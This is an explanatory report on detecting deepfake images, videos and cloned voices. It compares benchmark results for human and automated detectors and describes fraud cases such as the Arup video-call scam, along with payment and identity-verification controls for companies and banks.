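*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, September 2026) tested people and detectors on clips of one person speaking, as in a video message or a studio interview. The benchmark contains 271 real clips and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven generators. Google's Gemini 2.5 described each real clip based on four frames, and the generators made new clips from the descriptions. The three open generators also made a second set, starting from the first frame of each real clip. All clips are silent, five seconds long and at the same resolution, so a detector can't rely on differences in format.

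An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labeled clips from DF26 and two other collections. They caught 52.6% of DF26's fakes and correctly recognized 76.0% of its real clips. These rates average 64.3%, slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing, although the paper describes the 52.6% as near chance. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the other collections. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also reports that 271 survey participants, who watched silent clips, did poorly on the best fakes.

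The average combines very different detection rates for different generators. Volunteers labeled 76.5% of the Grok Imagine 1.0 clips as fake, but only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame. They also labeled 24.0% of real clips as fake, so they apparently could not distinguish those LTX clips from real video.

Shykula and colleagues then ran nine detectors published in 2025 and 2026 on DF26. The best, GenD-PE, had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random fake above a random real clip) of 69.7%. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it would miss about 36% of fakes and flag the same share of real clips. The median detector scored 54.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The nine had scored between 75.6% and 94.3% on Celeb-DF++, a collection of swapped and animated faces. The detector that scored 94.3% on that collection scored 49.8% on DF26.

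Detectors and people made different mistakes. The detector DFD-HR scored 83.8% on the LTX clips that fooled the volunteers, but 43.9% on the Grok clips that most volunteers caught. Another detector, Effort, scored 13.6% on Grok, which means it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than the Grok clips. Its ratings reflected a real difference between the two, but in the wrong direction.

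The likely reason is that all nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a set of manipulated faces from 2019. When the researchers retrained GenD-PE on official-statement clips from just one recent open generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, its AUROC on other kinds of clip rose from 66.5% to 96.8% for Grok and from 76.6% to 95.6% for Google's Veo 3.1. It stayed at about 70% for Kling 3.0. Retraining on LTX clips instead lowered the average over all generators. DF26 is therefore strong evidence against using detectors trained on old face swaps, but not evidence that recent video is undetectable. It included no commercial detectors, which may have more recent training data.

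### Real political fakes, hard images and damaged images

Fakes made in a laboratory may differ from the ones people share. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 political images and 173 videos from social media, each with outside evidence of whether it was real. On images, the best of 15 detectors from universities and a US government program had an AUROC of 74.8%, while four of nine commercial tools exceeded 94%. On video, the best commercial tool reached 78.0%.

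Most of the test images and videos were fake, so labeling everything fake would have been correct for 86.2% of the images and 81.5% of the videos. None of the three commercial video tools reached 81.5% accuracy. The tool Incode was 91.1% accurate on the images it accepted, but its AUROC was 52.7%, so its scores barely separated real images from fake ones. Several companies claimed more than 98% accuracy, while four of the tools tested were below 65%.

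GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest AUROC on images (96.6%) and videos (85.3%). Lin and colleagues suggest that paid models of this kind benefit from looking up information online. If so, GPT-5 may have identified some well-known fakes from fact-checkers' articles, and such lookups wouldn't help an insurer check an unpublished photograph.

*VendorBench-100* compares 36 tools on images chosen to be hard, such as near-identical face swaps and genuine photographs with small AI edits. Most of the images are at most 256 pixels on their longer side. Commercial tools again did better than open ones, with a median AUROC of 90.0% against 56.6%. Seven general-purpose models had a median of 63.2%. But the best open detector, DRCT, had a higher AUROC than all seven of them and one of the five commercial tools. With 100 images and a single run, small differences in scores are weak evidence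 that one tool is better than another.

In *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) report much better results from a competition. The data covered 42 generators, and the organizers kept most of the newest ones out of the training set they supplied. They also damaged half of the test images with one to five changes each, such as blur, noise or compression. The winning team scored 99.7% on clean images and 97.2% on damaged ones. It had collected millions of training images, including some from recent commercial generators, so some generators in the test may not have been new to its detector.

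Hopf and colleagues' competition used damaged face swaps and animated faces, and the winning team scored 91.7%. It had come ninth in the other competition with a similar design, scoring 99.5% on clean images but 83.4% on damaged ones.

The table shows the best and median AUROC in each test. The tests used different material, so readers can't use the scores to rank detectors from different rows.

| Test | Detectors | Best | Median |
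|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking videos (Shykula and colleagues) | 9 research | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Political videos (Lin and colleagues) | 15 university and government | 73.7% | 66.0% |
| Political videos (Lin and colleagues) | 3 commercial | 78.0% | 59.4% |
| Political images (Lin and colleagues) | 15 university and government | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Political images (Lin and colleagues) | 9 commercial | 96.2% | 85.7% |
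| Hard images (*VendorBench-100*) | 24 open | 86.6% | 56.6% |
| Hard images (*VendorBench-100*) | 5 commercial | 97.9% | 90.0% |
| Damaged images (Gushchin and colleagues) | Top 9 teams | 97.2% | 87.3% |
| Damaged faces (Hopf and colleagues) | Top 7 teams | 91.7% | 85.2% |

Commercial tools probably do better on images because their makers keep updating them with new fakes, while researchers often publish a detector without updating it afterward. However, a company can retrain an open detector on its own material and run it without sending customers' photographs to a vendor. Commercial tools may also reject some files. Incode, for example, only accepts pictures with a large enough face, so it can't check a photograph of a dented car.

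### Why laboratory scores do not carry over

Image and video detectors, like text detectors, can fail on generators missing from their training data. In DF26, the PwTF-DVD detector scored 92.9% on clips that Wan 2.2 made from text but 26.7% on clips from Veo 3.1, so a single average would poorly predict its performance on either set of clips.

Ordinary processing also damages the evidence. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and discards fine detail from each, including some that reveals a generator. It also adds its own regular patterns. Shrinking a picture merges neighboring pixels, which can remove a periodic trace or change its spacing. Many detectors shrink faces to a fixed size before analyzing them, so they may lose detail even from a good original.

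Enhancement software can repair the faults that detectors look for. Pirogov and Artemev, who work for the identity-checking company Sumsub, describe how fraudsters use it to smooth skin, correct lighting and sharpen features. The pair made more than 500,000 face swaps with two common tools and tested six open detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUROC above 60%, and compression or enhancement could reduce performance significantly. People also use enhancement software for honest purposes, such as restoring old family photographs, so traces of it don't prove deception.

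The genuine pictures in a laboratory set can be as unrepresentative as the fakes. Lin and colleagues found that sets for training detectors often contain sharp celebrity portraits, while the real political images were mostly small and heavily compressed. A detector trained on such portraits may treat poor quality as a sign of forgery. When the researchers further compressed, blurred or rotated the political images, most detectors' scores hardly changed, probably because social media sites had already caused most of the loss in quality.

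### What a simple probe achieves on standard benchmarks

*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (Pagon, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) tested linear probes on general-purpose models, using the benchmarks on which researchers compare specialized detectors. On AIGVDBench, which covers 31 video generators, a probe trained on real videos and fakes from only one generator reached an average AUROC of 88.5%, compared with 89.8% for the best published detector, and beat eight of the top ten. On Celeb-DF++, a probe scored 79.7%, compared with 83.0% for the best detector, and beat the other seven listed.

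The comparison slightly favors the probes, because a vision model processes a picture in many layers and the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test itself. Even so, a lead of one or three points is weak evidence that a complicated detector has learned something special about forgery. Pagon and colleagues recommend that anyone building a benchmark first check how much of it a probe can solve.

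They also found that fakes were usually easier to detect when the vision model represented them similarly to the fakes used in training. A new generator may therefore make a benchmark only slightly harder if its output resembles fakes already in the training set. The video probe's average combined scores ranging from 63% for one generator to 100% for the one it had trained on.

Pagon and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mostly test general understanding of images and video, since nobody trained the underlying models to find deepfakes. Zhou and colleagues' findings make this less certain. If DINOv3's training data included many AI-generated images from the web, it may have learned, without labels, to recognize traces that generators leave, and a probe that uses those traces is actually detecting synthetic content. Under either explanation, a high score on these benchmarks doesn't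 show that a detector's specialized parts are useful.

### What a security team can do with a score

Even a mediocre detector can help sort cases for review. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claim photographs a month, of which 100 are synthetic, and its detector flags 60% of the fakes and 4% of the genuine photographs. Staff would review 456 photographs and find 60 fakes. A random sample of the same size would contain about five. The other 40 fakes would go unflagged, so the insurer should also review a small random sample of the unflagged photographs to estimate how many fakes the detector misses.

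A score can also be one of several signals. In this example, a flagged photograph has about a 13% chance of being synthetic. If the insurer also finds a warning sign that is ten times as common with synthetic pictures as with genuine ones, the chance rises to about 60%, assuming the two signals are independent. A second detector built on the same vision model may make the same mistakes as the first, so the claim history or a search for earlier copies of the picture is likely to add more information.

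A score alone is rarely enough reason to refuse a claim. *VendorBench-100* suggests that its two leading tools could plausibly work without human review, but the better of them wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 genuine images. Two other commercial tools, TruthScan and Hive, flagged none of the 21 but missed about two-thirds of the fakes. A tool that flags none of 21 genuine images could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 13%. At that rate, the insurer would accuse about 1,300 honest customers every month.

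The insurer should therefore test the detector on its own photographs after they have gone through its usual upload process. If the detector flags none of 300 representative genuine photographs, its true false-positive rate is probably below 1%. To measure how many fakes the detector misses, the insurer needs fresh examples from current generators. It should repeat both tests whenever the vendor updates the detector.

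A high detector score can justify refusing automatic approval if the customer can send the original file or have someone inspect the car. A bank can switch to another method when a live video identity check looks suspicious. A low score shouldn't override other warning signs.

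## Detecting cloned voices

Speaker verification software checks whether a recorded voice matches a particular person's, and spoofing detection software checks whether a machine produced it. A bank that uses only speaker verification may let in anyone who has a good clone of a customer's voice.

### Why a clone can pass a voice check

When a bank customer enrolls, a neural network converts a sample of their speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. On a later call, the network makes another embedding from the caller's speech, and the software measures how similar the two are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the bank treats the caller as the customer.

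Developers of cloning models want the same high similarity, and the team behind ZONOS3-Mini used such a score in training. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a verification model with a false acceptance rate of only 0.01% on genuine speech. Clones from three systems got past it at high rates. Their average similarity to the target was above 0.55, close to the 0.6 to 0.8 typical of two genuine recordings of one person. A stricter threshold would therefore reject some real customers along with the clones.

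A spoofing detector looks for traces of the generation process, so it doesn't need the speaker's identity. It can't replace speaker verification, because an impostor using their own voice would pass the detector. A stolen recording of the customer might pass both tests.

### How detectors analyze speech

Many detectors start from a spectrogram, an image of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. Speech generators often produce a similar image first, then use a program called a vocoder to turn it into a sound wave. The vocoder has to fill in fine detail, and its errors can be visible in the spectrogram even when listeners don't hear them.

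Older detectors measure features that researchers chose by hand, such as the resonances of the speaker's throat and mouth. Others learn directly from the sound wave. AASIST, a common baseline, processes four seconds of audio at a time. Like the newer image detectors, most of the best recent voice detectors build on a large pretrained model, such as wav2vec 2.0, which learned general patterns of speech from many unlabeled recordings. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, 2026) found that the choice of pretrained model determines which frequencies a detector relies on. This matters for phone calls, which may carry only a narrow range of frequencies.

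### Equal error rate

Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags equals the share of synthetic recordings it misses. Suppose a detector gives ten genuine recordings scores of 5, 10, 12, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 60 and 70, and ten synthetic recordings scores of 40, 50, 55, 65, 75, 80, 85, 90, 92 and 95. If it flags every recording that scores 55 or higher, it wrongly flags two genuine recordings and misses two synthetic ones, so the EER is 20%.

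A bank could avoid false alarms on these recordings by raising the threshold to 71, but the detector would then miss four clones. At a threshold of 40, it would catch every clone but wrongly flag three genuine recordings. A detector that guesses at random has an EER of about 50%.

### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting spoofed speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth, whose main test contains 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 synthetic ones. The genuine speech comes from audiobooks that volunteers recorded on many different devices. The people who made the clones could test them on practice detectors and improve them. None of the 16 kinds of attack in the test appeared in the training data.

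The organizers' speaker verifier had an EER of 5% when it only had to tell people apart, but its EER was much higher against clones. AASIST's EER was about 2% on the 2019 test and 29.1% on this one. The best team that used only the competition's training data reached 8.6%, and the best team that could also use outside data and pretrained models reached 2.6%.

A separate track combined speaker verification with spoofing detection. Systems were penalized for rejecting the right person, accepting a stranger or accepting a clone, so lower scores were better. The verifier alone scored 0.69, and the best combined system scored 0.08.

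The 2.6% figure depends on choosing the threshold after seeing the answers. The organizers also calculated a threshold in advance from assumed penalties for each type of error. At that threshold, the same system would have accepted every clone because its scores, though they ranked recordings well, were on the wrong scale.

Commercial detectors now do much better on this test. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report an EER of 0.14% for their company's detector. They also cite a public leaderboard on which four competitors score between 0.38% and 0.79%. The test material is public, though, so developers have had time to prepare for attacks like these.

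### Recordings from outside the laboratory

Clones on social media are harder to detect. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 24,529 clips of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven platforms. Eleven published detectors had equal error rates (EERs) between 40% and 50% on these clips. One detector with an EER near 50% had scored 0.15% on the 2019 ASVspoof test. Training the same design on a different collection of celebrity speech lowered its EER from 49.4% to 27.7%. Some labels may be wrong, because the researchers labeled some clips fake when the words clearly didn't fit the speaker's known views.

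*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) also found that training data greatly affects accuracy. On audio that circulated in 2024, the best commercial detector was 89% accurate, while three open detectors did about as well as guessing. After retraining on part of this audio, the best open detector was 86% accurate on the rest.

The organizers of two 2026 competitions tried to reproduce such conditions. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that used 102,726 recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including regional varieties, with speech from ten generators. Software added compression, echo, music and other changes. An older detector had an EER of 42.6%, while the best team's detector, which could be trained on any public data, had an EER of 5.1%.

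*AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams could train detectors only on the organizers' data and were tested on speech from generators not in that data. The top five teams' detectors caught nearly all the speech from most generators, but on average only 73% of the speech produced with a vocoder called BigVGAN. Their false alarms were more worrying. On one collection of genuine recordings, the share each detector recognized as genuine ranged from 17% to 80%, although they did much better on most other collections.

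### Phone lines, noise and partial fakes

Phone networks use codecs, programs that compress speech for transmission and rebuild it at the other end. Compression can remove the evidence a detector needs. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) found that the equal error rate (EER) of a detector using 36 hand-chosen features rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the codecs differed from those in training. In *SONAR* (2025), another detector's EER rose from about 6% to nearly 50% as the researchers cut the sampling rate from 16,000 to 4,000 measurements a second. Retraining on similarly limited audio restored most of the accuracy.

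Detectors built for compressed speech work well with ordinary phone codecs. The system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) was tested on ASVspoof 5, where its equal error rate varied more with the type of attack (0.5% to 7.7%) than with the codec (2.9% to 4.5%).

Newer neural codecs cause a different problem because they compress speech into short codes and generate the sound again from those codes, much as some cloning models do. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that two of these codecs, at low data rates, mainly made genuine speech harder to recognize as genuine. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) warns that a detector that has learned a codec's traces may flag real callers if the phone service uses the same codec.

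Selvarajan and colleagues tested the same version of their detector under many conditions, which makes it easier to see what causes errors. Their employer sells the detector, but the results show serious weaknesses in it.

| Recordings | Fakes caught | Genuine recordings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5, with phone and internet codecs | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Social media clips (ML-ITW) | 78.8% | 4.3% |
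| Recent voice clones, original files | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| The same kinds of clone, played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded | 57.6% | 0.6% |
| Genuine recordings with less than 10% replaced by synthetic speech | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The low detection rate for partial fakes matters for recorded evidence, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The detector caught about a third of single-word edits when the rest of the recording was untouched. It caught all of them when the whole file had passed through the editing tool's neural codec, so it was apparently responding to the codec rather than the edit.

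Results also vary by language. The detector wrongly flagged 22% of genuine Polish recordings in one collection, but less than 5% in each of seven other languages. On ML-ITW, it caught 97% of Spanish fakes but only 23% of Russian ones, though the Russian sample had just 44 fakes. AASIST did much better on the Russian clips than on the Spanish ones, so language alone can't explain the gap. *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) reports a lowest EER of 13% to 24% on compressed Russian speech, depending on the codec, and 29% with added noise.

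Background music lowered detectors' accuracy by about 18% in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. Short clips are also hard to classify. In *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025), giving the AASIST detector longer stretches of speech, with no other change, cut its detection cost by 24%.

### How well people recognize clones

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports tests using clones of 220 Americans' voices made with ElevenLabs' commercial service. In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be synthetic. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two genuine clips of one person and 11% for genuine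 clips of two people who sounded alike.

Another 300 listeners judged single clips, knowing that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices, and were more accurate with longer clips. Most clips were only a few seconds long and the speakers were strangers, so the study doesn't show how well a bookkeeper would recognize a clone of a director they talk to every day.

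People may also be growing too suspicious. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game with results from a similar game in 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, even though the newer game included much newer generators. Accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong think people have come to distrust real recordings. That is plausible, but the newer game also took genuine clips from collections that didn't exist in 2021, and rougher recordings may explain some of the drop.

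Practice doesn't help much. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, but many had stopped by then, and those who continued may have been better to begin with. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to synthetic speech without improving their answers. A short course is therefore unlikely to turn a company's staff into reliable detectors.

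### Screening a live call

Most detectors analyze a finished recording, but a bank needs the result while the caller is still on the line. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes detection on streaming audio as understudied. A detector that needs four seconds of the caller's speech can't give a full result when the caller has said only "yes" and a date of birth. Silence, hold music and the bank employee's voice don't count toward the four seconds.

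Checking repeatedly during a call gives the detector more evidence but also more chances to raise a false alarm. A caller who speaks for two minutes produces 30 four-second segments. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, 26% of genuine callers will set off at least one. The share would be lower in practice because the voice and phone line stay the same, which makes the errors related. One team in the AT-ADD competition split each recording into overlapping segments and used the median score. This stops one odd segment from deciding the result, but it could also miss a clone used for only one sentence.

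Suppose a bank receives 20,000 calls a day, ten of which use cloned voices. If its detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine callers, it would flag nine clones and about 200 customers each day. If each flag leads to a three-minute check, the false alarms would take about ten hours of staff time a day. If the bank instead screens only the 500 calls that request a large transfer or a new phone number, and eight of the clones are among them, the detector would flag about seven clones and five customers.

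Some customers flagged for using a synthetic voice may be doing so honestly, for example because they lost their own to illness, so a flag should lead to another way of confirming the request rather than a locked account.

Live screening also analyzes the speech of every caller, nearly all of whom are honest. Barrington and colleagues point out that monitoring all phone and video calls would raise privacy concerns. A spoofing detector can reduce the intrusion because, unlike a speaker verifier, it doesn't need a stored voice sample from each customer. The bank could delete the audio after scoring it, but would then have less evidence if a customer disputed the result.

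### Voice as a password

In February 2023, a Vice reporter used a free AI-generated recording of their own voice to get into their Lloyds Bank account, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023). Privacy advocates urged banks to stop using voice authentication. A voice is a weak secret because anyone who hears it can record it, and the customer can't replace it after someone copies it.

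Banks still use voice authentication. An undated article in ABA Banking Journal, an industry publication, describes it as widely used and trusted by customers, and recommends extra checks when a doubtful voice match coincides with suspicious activity. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in August that banks were exploring real-time voice analysis, typically as one layer among several checks. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, the analyst Tiffani Montez similarly advises banks to combine several kinds of evidence throughout a session, though neither her advice nor the Journal's is a regulator's rule.

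Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Voice ID, its speaker verification service for call centers, in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant who blames poor investment in the product. Amazon also directed customers to another voice security company, so the closure is weak evidence that the industry is abandoning voice verification. A bank that keeps voice checks could reasonably ask fewer questions before a balance inquiry if the caller's voice matches, but a match shouldn't be enough to authorize a transfer.

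## Verifying a person or a request without relying on detection

Before a company pays, it needs to know whether someone authorized to request the payment did so. A detector can only estimate whether a voice or face is synthetic. Suppose a fraudster posing as an outside lawyer convinces the wholesaler's finance director that the company is secretly buying a competitor. The director then phones the bookkeeper and asks for an urgent transfer. Even a perfect detector would pass the call, because the voice is the director's own. Senior people have fallen for such stories. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a loss of nearly €100 million at a bank whose chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer.

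A good detector may also flag a genuine request, for example if the director makes it on a video call with a skin-smoothing filter.

An out-of-band check confirms a request through a second channel that the requester did not choose, such as a call to a number already on file. It doesn't depend on how convincing the original message looked or sounded.

### The Arup fraud, step by step

In January 2024, criminals stole about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) from the engineering firm Arup through its Hong Kong office. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, gives the official account without naming the company.

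In mid-January, an employee in the finance department received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) in the UK. It mentioned confidential transactions and invited the employee to a group video call. The fraud could have ended at this point if Arup had required staff to confirm any unusual payment by calling the CFO's office on a number from the company directory. Such a rule must also cover confidential transactions, because secrecy gives the employee a reason not to ask colleagues.

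In a HK$200 million scam in Hong Kong, everyone on a video call except the victim was fake. Police said the criminals had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the supposed CFO spent most of the call giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. Police believe the video was pre-recorded, so an unexpected question would probably have exposed it. The other supposed colleagues added no independent evidence, because whoever set up the call controlled all of them.

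The fraudster then continued by instant message. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, the South China Morning Post reports. The payment system could have held the first transfer to each new account until a second person had contacted the CFO separately. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million. If they were similar in size, stopping the fraud after the first would have saved about HK$187 million. A limit on total payments to new accounts would also have reduced the loss.

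The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, according to Fortune (2024). Making the same check before the first transfer would have prevented the whole loss. Police received a report on 29 January, after all the money had gone.

In the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that none of the company's systems had been compromised, so intrusion detection software would have had nothing to detect. Arup declined to give details during the investigation, so it is unclear which payment controls it had.

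The method worked again that May, when an employee at another multinational received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a UK CFO, joined a video call of nearly 30 minutes and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million. The fraudster had altered public videos and played them during the call.

### The Ferrari attempt

In July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported an attempt to impersonate Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Another executive first received WhatsApp messages about a big planned acquisition, according to The Drive's *Ferrari Thwarted an AI Deepfake Scammer Posing as Its CEO*. A caller whose voice imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent then asked for help with an urgent, confidential transaction.

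The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice and told the caller they needed to identify him. When the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

Both frauds used a senior person's identity, a secret deal and a channel the attacker had chosen. The Ferrari executive tested the caller's knowledge, which voice cloning doesn't copy. But the executive did so only after hearing something odd, and a better clone might not have raised suspicion. An attacker who had broken into Vigna's mailbox might also have found the book's title. Hanging up and calling Vigna on a known number would have been a stronger test, and a company can require it for every such request, even when the employee isn't suspicious.

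Hong Kong police suggest asking a video caller to turn their head and watching for faults in the picture. This may expose a recording or a poor face swap, but live fakes can move too. Greig made a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software. It wasn't very convincing, but he was an amateur and the tools have since improved.

### What the loss figures leave out

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts 2025 losses from business email compromise at $3.05 billion across 24,768 complaints, or about $123,000 each. This category includes most frauds like Arup's. Only 135 of these complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, were labeled "AI related". Across all types of crime, complaints with that label accounted for $893 million in losses, including $632 million from investment scams.

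The FBI's label means only that the complaint mentioned AI. It misses victims who never realized a voice was cloned and includes people who only suspected AI. It covers about 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise. Barracuda's researchers, using text detectors, estimated that AI had written 14% of such emails. These figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the label misses many cases.

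The FBI's totals also don't separate cloned voices from fake video or AI-written emails, or impersonated executives from impersonated suppliers, so the $893 million is not an estimate of losses to deepfakes, and nobody can derive one from the report. Other official statistics have similar gaps. Hong Kong police began counting deepfake frauds separately in 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024. But they keep no such count for blackmail because they regard AI as a tool rather than a category of crime, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* of July 2026.

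Some stolen money can be recovered. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. This rate covers only cases where the FBI requested a freeze, usually soon after the transfer. In one case, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that the FBI had flagged in an earlier fraud. The receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions, which turned out to be fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the payment.

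### Controls and their weak points

A call-back is only as reliable as the number dialed. The World Economic Forum (2025) recommends calling numbers the company has verified in advance. An employee who takes the number from the suspicious email, or from a record the attacker has already changed, will reach the attacker. Criminals can also take over a victim's mobile number by persuading the phone company to move it to their own device (a SIM swap), so calling a switchboard or a second contact is safer for large sums.

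A call-back confirms only that the person made the request. If someone posing as a lawyer has deceived a finance director, the director will honestly confirm requesting the transfer. Someone therefore also has to check the reason for the payment, for example by calling the law firm's main office.

Two-person approval can catch a fraud that has already deceived one employee. In November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges against three people over an alleged $129 million scheme to impersonate executives and lawyers (US Department of Justice, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the indictment's account of an attempt to take about $2.85 million from a New York investment bank. An employee received an email in the chief executive's name with a confidentiality agreement and the name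 of an outside lawyer to call. The employee authorized a wire transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it. The three are presumed innocent, and extradition requests are pending.

The alleged script also shows how criminals try to stop a second person from getting involved. Brinsa reports that if an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, the fake lawyer was to reply that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. Asking a colleague would then feel like disobeying the chief executive. A payment system that requires a second approval before releasing money doesn't leave the employee to decide whether to involve someone else. But the second approval adds little protection if the approver looks only at the same forged email, or approves dozens of payments an hour without reading them.

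A shared phrase, or safe word, lets two people recognize each other on a call. It requires no special equipment, so it suits families and small teams. However, anyone who hears the phrase can repeat it, so an employee who says it first to an impostor gives it away. People also forget phrases they rarely use, or write them in emails that an attacker may read. The people sharing the phrase should agree on it in person and change it after each use.

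Cryptographic sign-in replaces shared secrets with a key that stays on a person's phone or a small hardware device. When the finance director signs in to the payment system, the system sends a random number and the device signs it. The signature works only for that site and that attempt, so a fake website can't reuse it. A cloned voice doesn't help an attacker produce the signature. If the director has to submit payment requests through this system, the bookkeeper can ignore any that arrive by phone.

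Attackers then look for ways around the key. They may call the help desk in the director's voice, report a lost phone and ask to register a new one. Replacing a device therefore needs a check at least as strict as the original registration. The key also can't prevent a deceived director from signing a genuine request for a fraudulent payment, and suppliers may not have accounts in the wholesaler's system.

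Employers face a related problem with impostors who apply for remote jobs. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lip movements don't match the voice, or a cough is audible but not visible. Losses in AI-related employment complaints were fairly small, at $12.6 million in 2025, but the impostors generally seem to want access to company networks. The FBI also identified dozens of companies targeted by North Korean IT workers seeking jobs under false pretenses. Some of these workers have stolen company data.

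A deepfake detector won't flag an applicant who shows their own face under someone else's name. An employer can learn more by calling a former employer on a number it found independently, and by having the new employee collect their laptop in person and show an identity document. One person may still attend the interview and collect the laptop while another does the work, so the employer should repeat the identity check later and give new staff access only to what they need.

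### Checking an identity remotely

Banks and employers often check identity through a phone app. The software examines a photograph of an identity document, compares its portrait with a selfie, and runs a liveness test to assess whether a real person is in front of the camera. The test can be active, requiring the user to do something such as turn their head, or passive, analyzing only the image.

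In a presentation attack, the attacker holds a printed photograph, a screen or a mask up to the camera, which may record glare, a screen's pixel pattern or a lack of depth. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds video to the app, for example with software that the app mistakes for a real camera. This video has no glare or screen edges. To stop the attack, the app has to verify that the video came directly from a real camera on a phone that nobody has tampered with. It can also flash an unpredictable sequence of colors on the screen and look for the reflection on the user's face, though a good live fake may imitate that.

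The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems against presentation attacks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems but only one of the 12 passive systems kept the share of accepted attacks within the test's limit. That passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and took 2.3 seconds. An active system from Idemia Public Security accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds.

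One active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users. The vendor Identy.io announced in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that it was the only one of the 18 with no accepted attacks. The active tests had real users go through the whole process, while the passive tests used previously collected samples, so the times and error rates aren't fully comparable.

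The other parts of the check have weaknesses too. Only five of 16 systems for matching a selfie to a document met all the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The median system's false-match rate rose elevenfold when impostors were demographically similar to the real person. None of the seven document checkers was robust, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

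ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness systems, covers presentation attacks. Neither a certificate under it nor a good result in the US test is evidence that a system can stop injected video. A European technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection separately, so a buyer should ask for results from both kinds of test.

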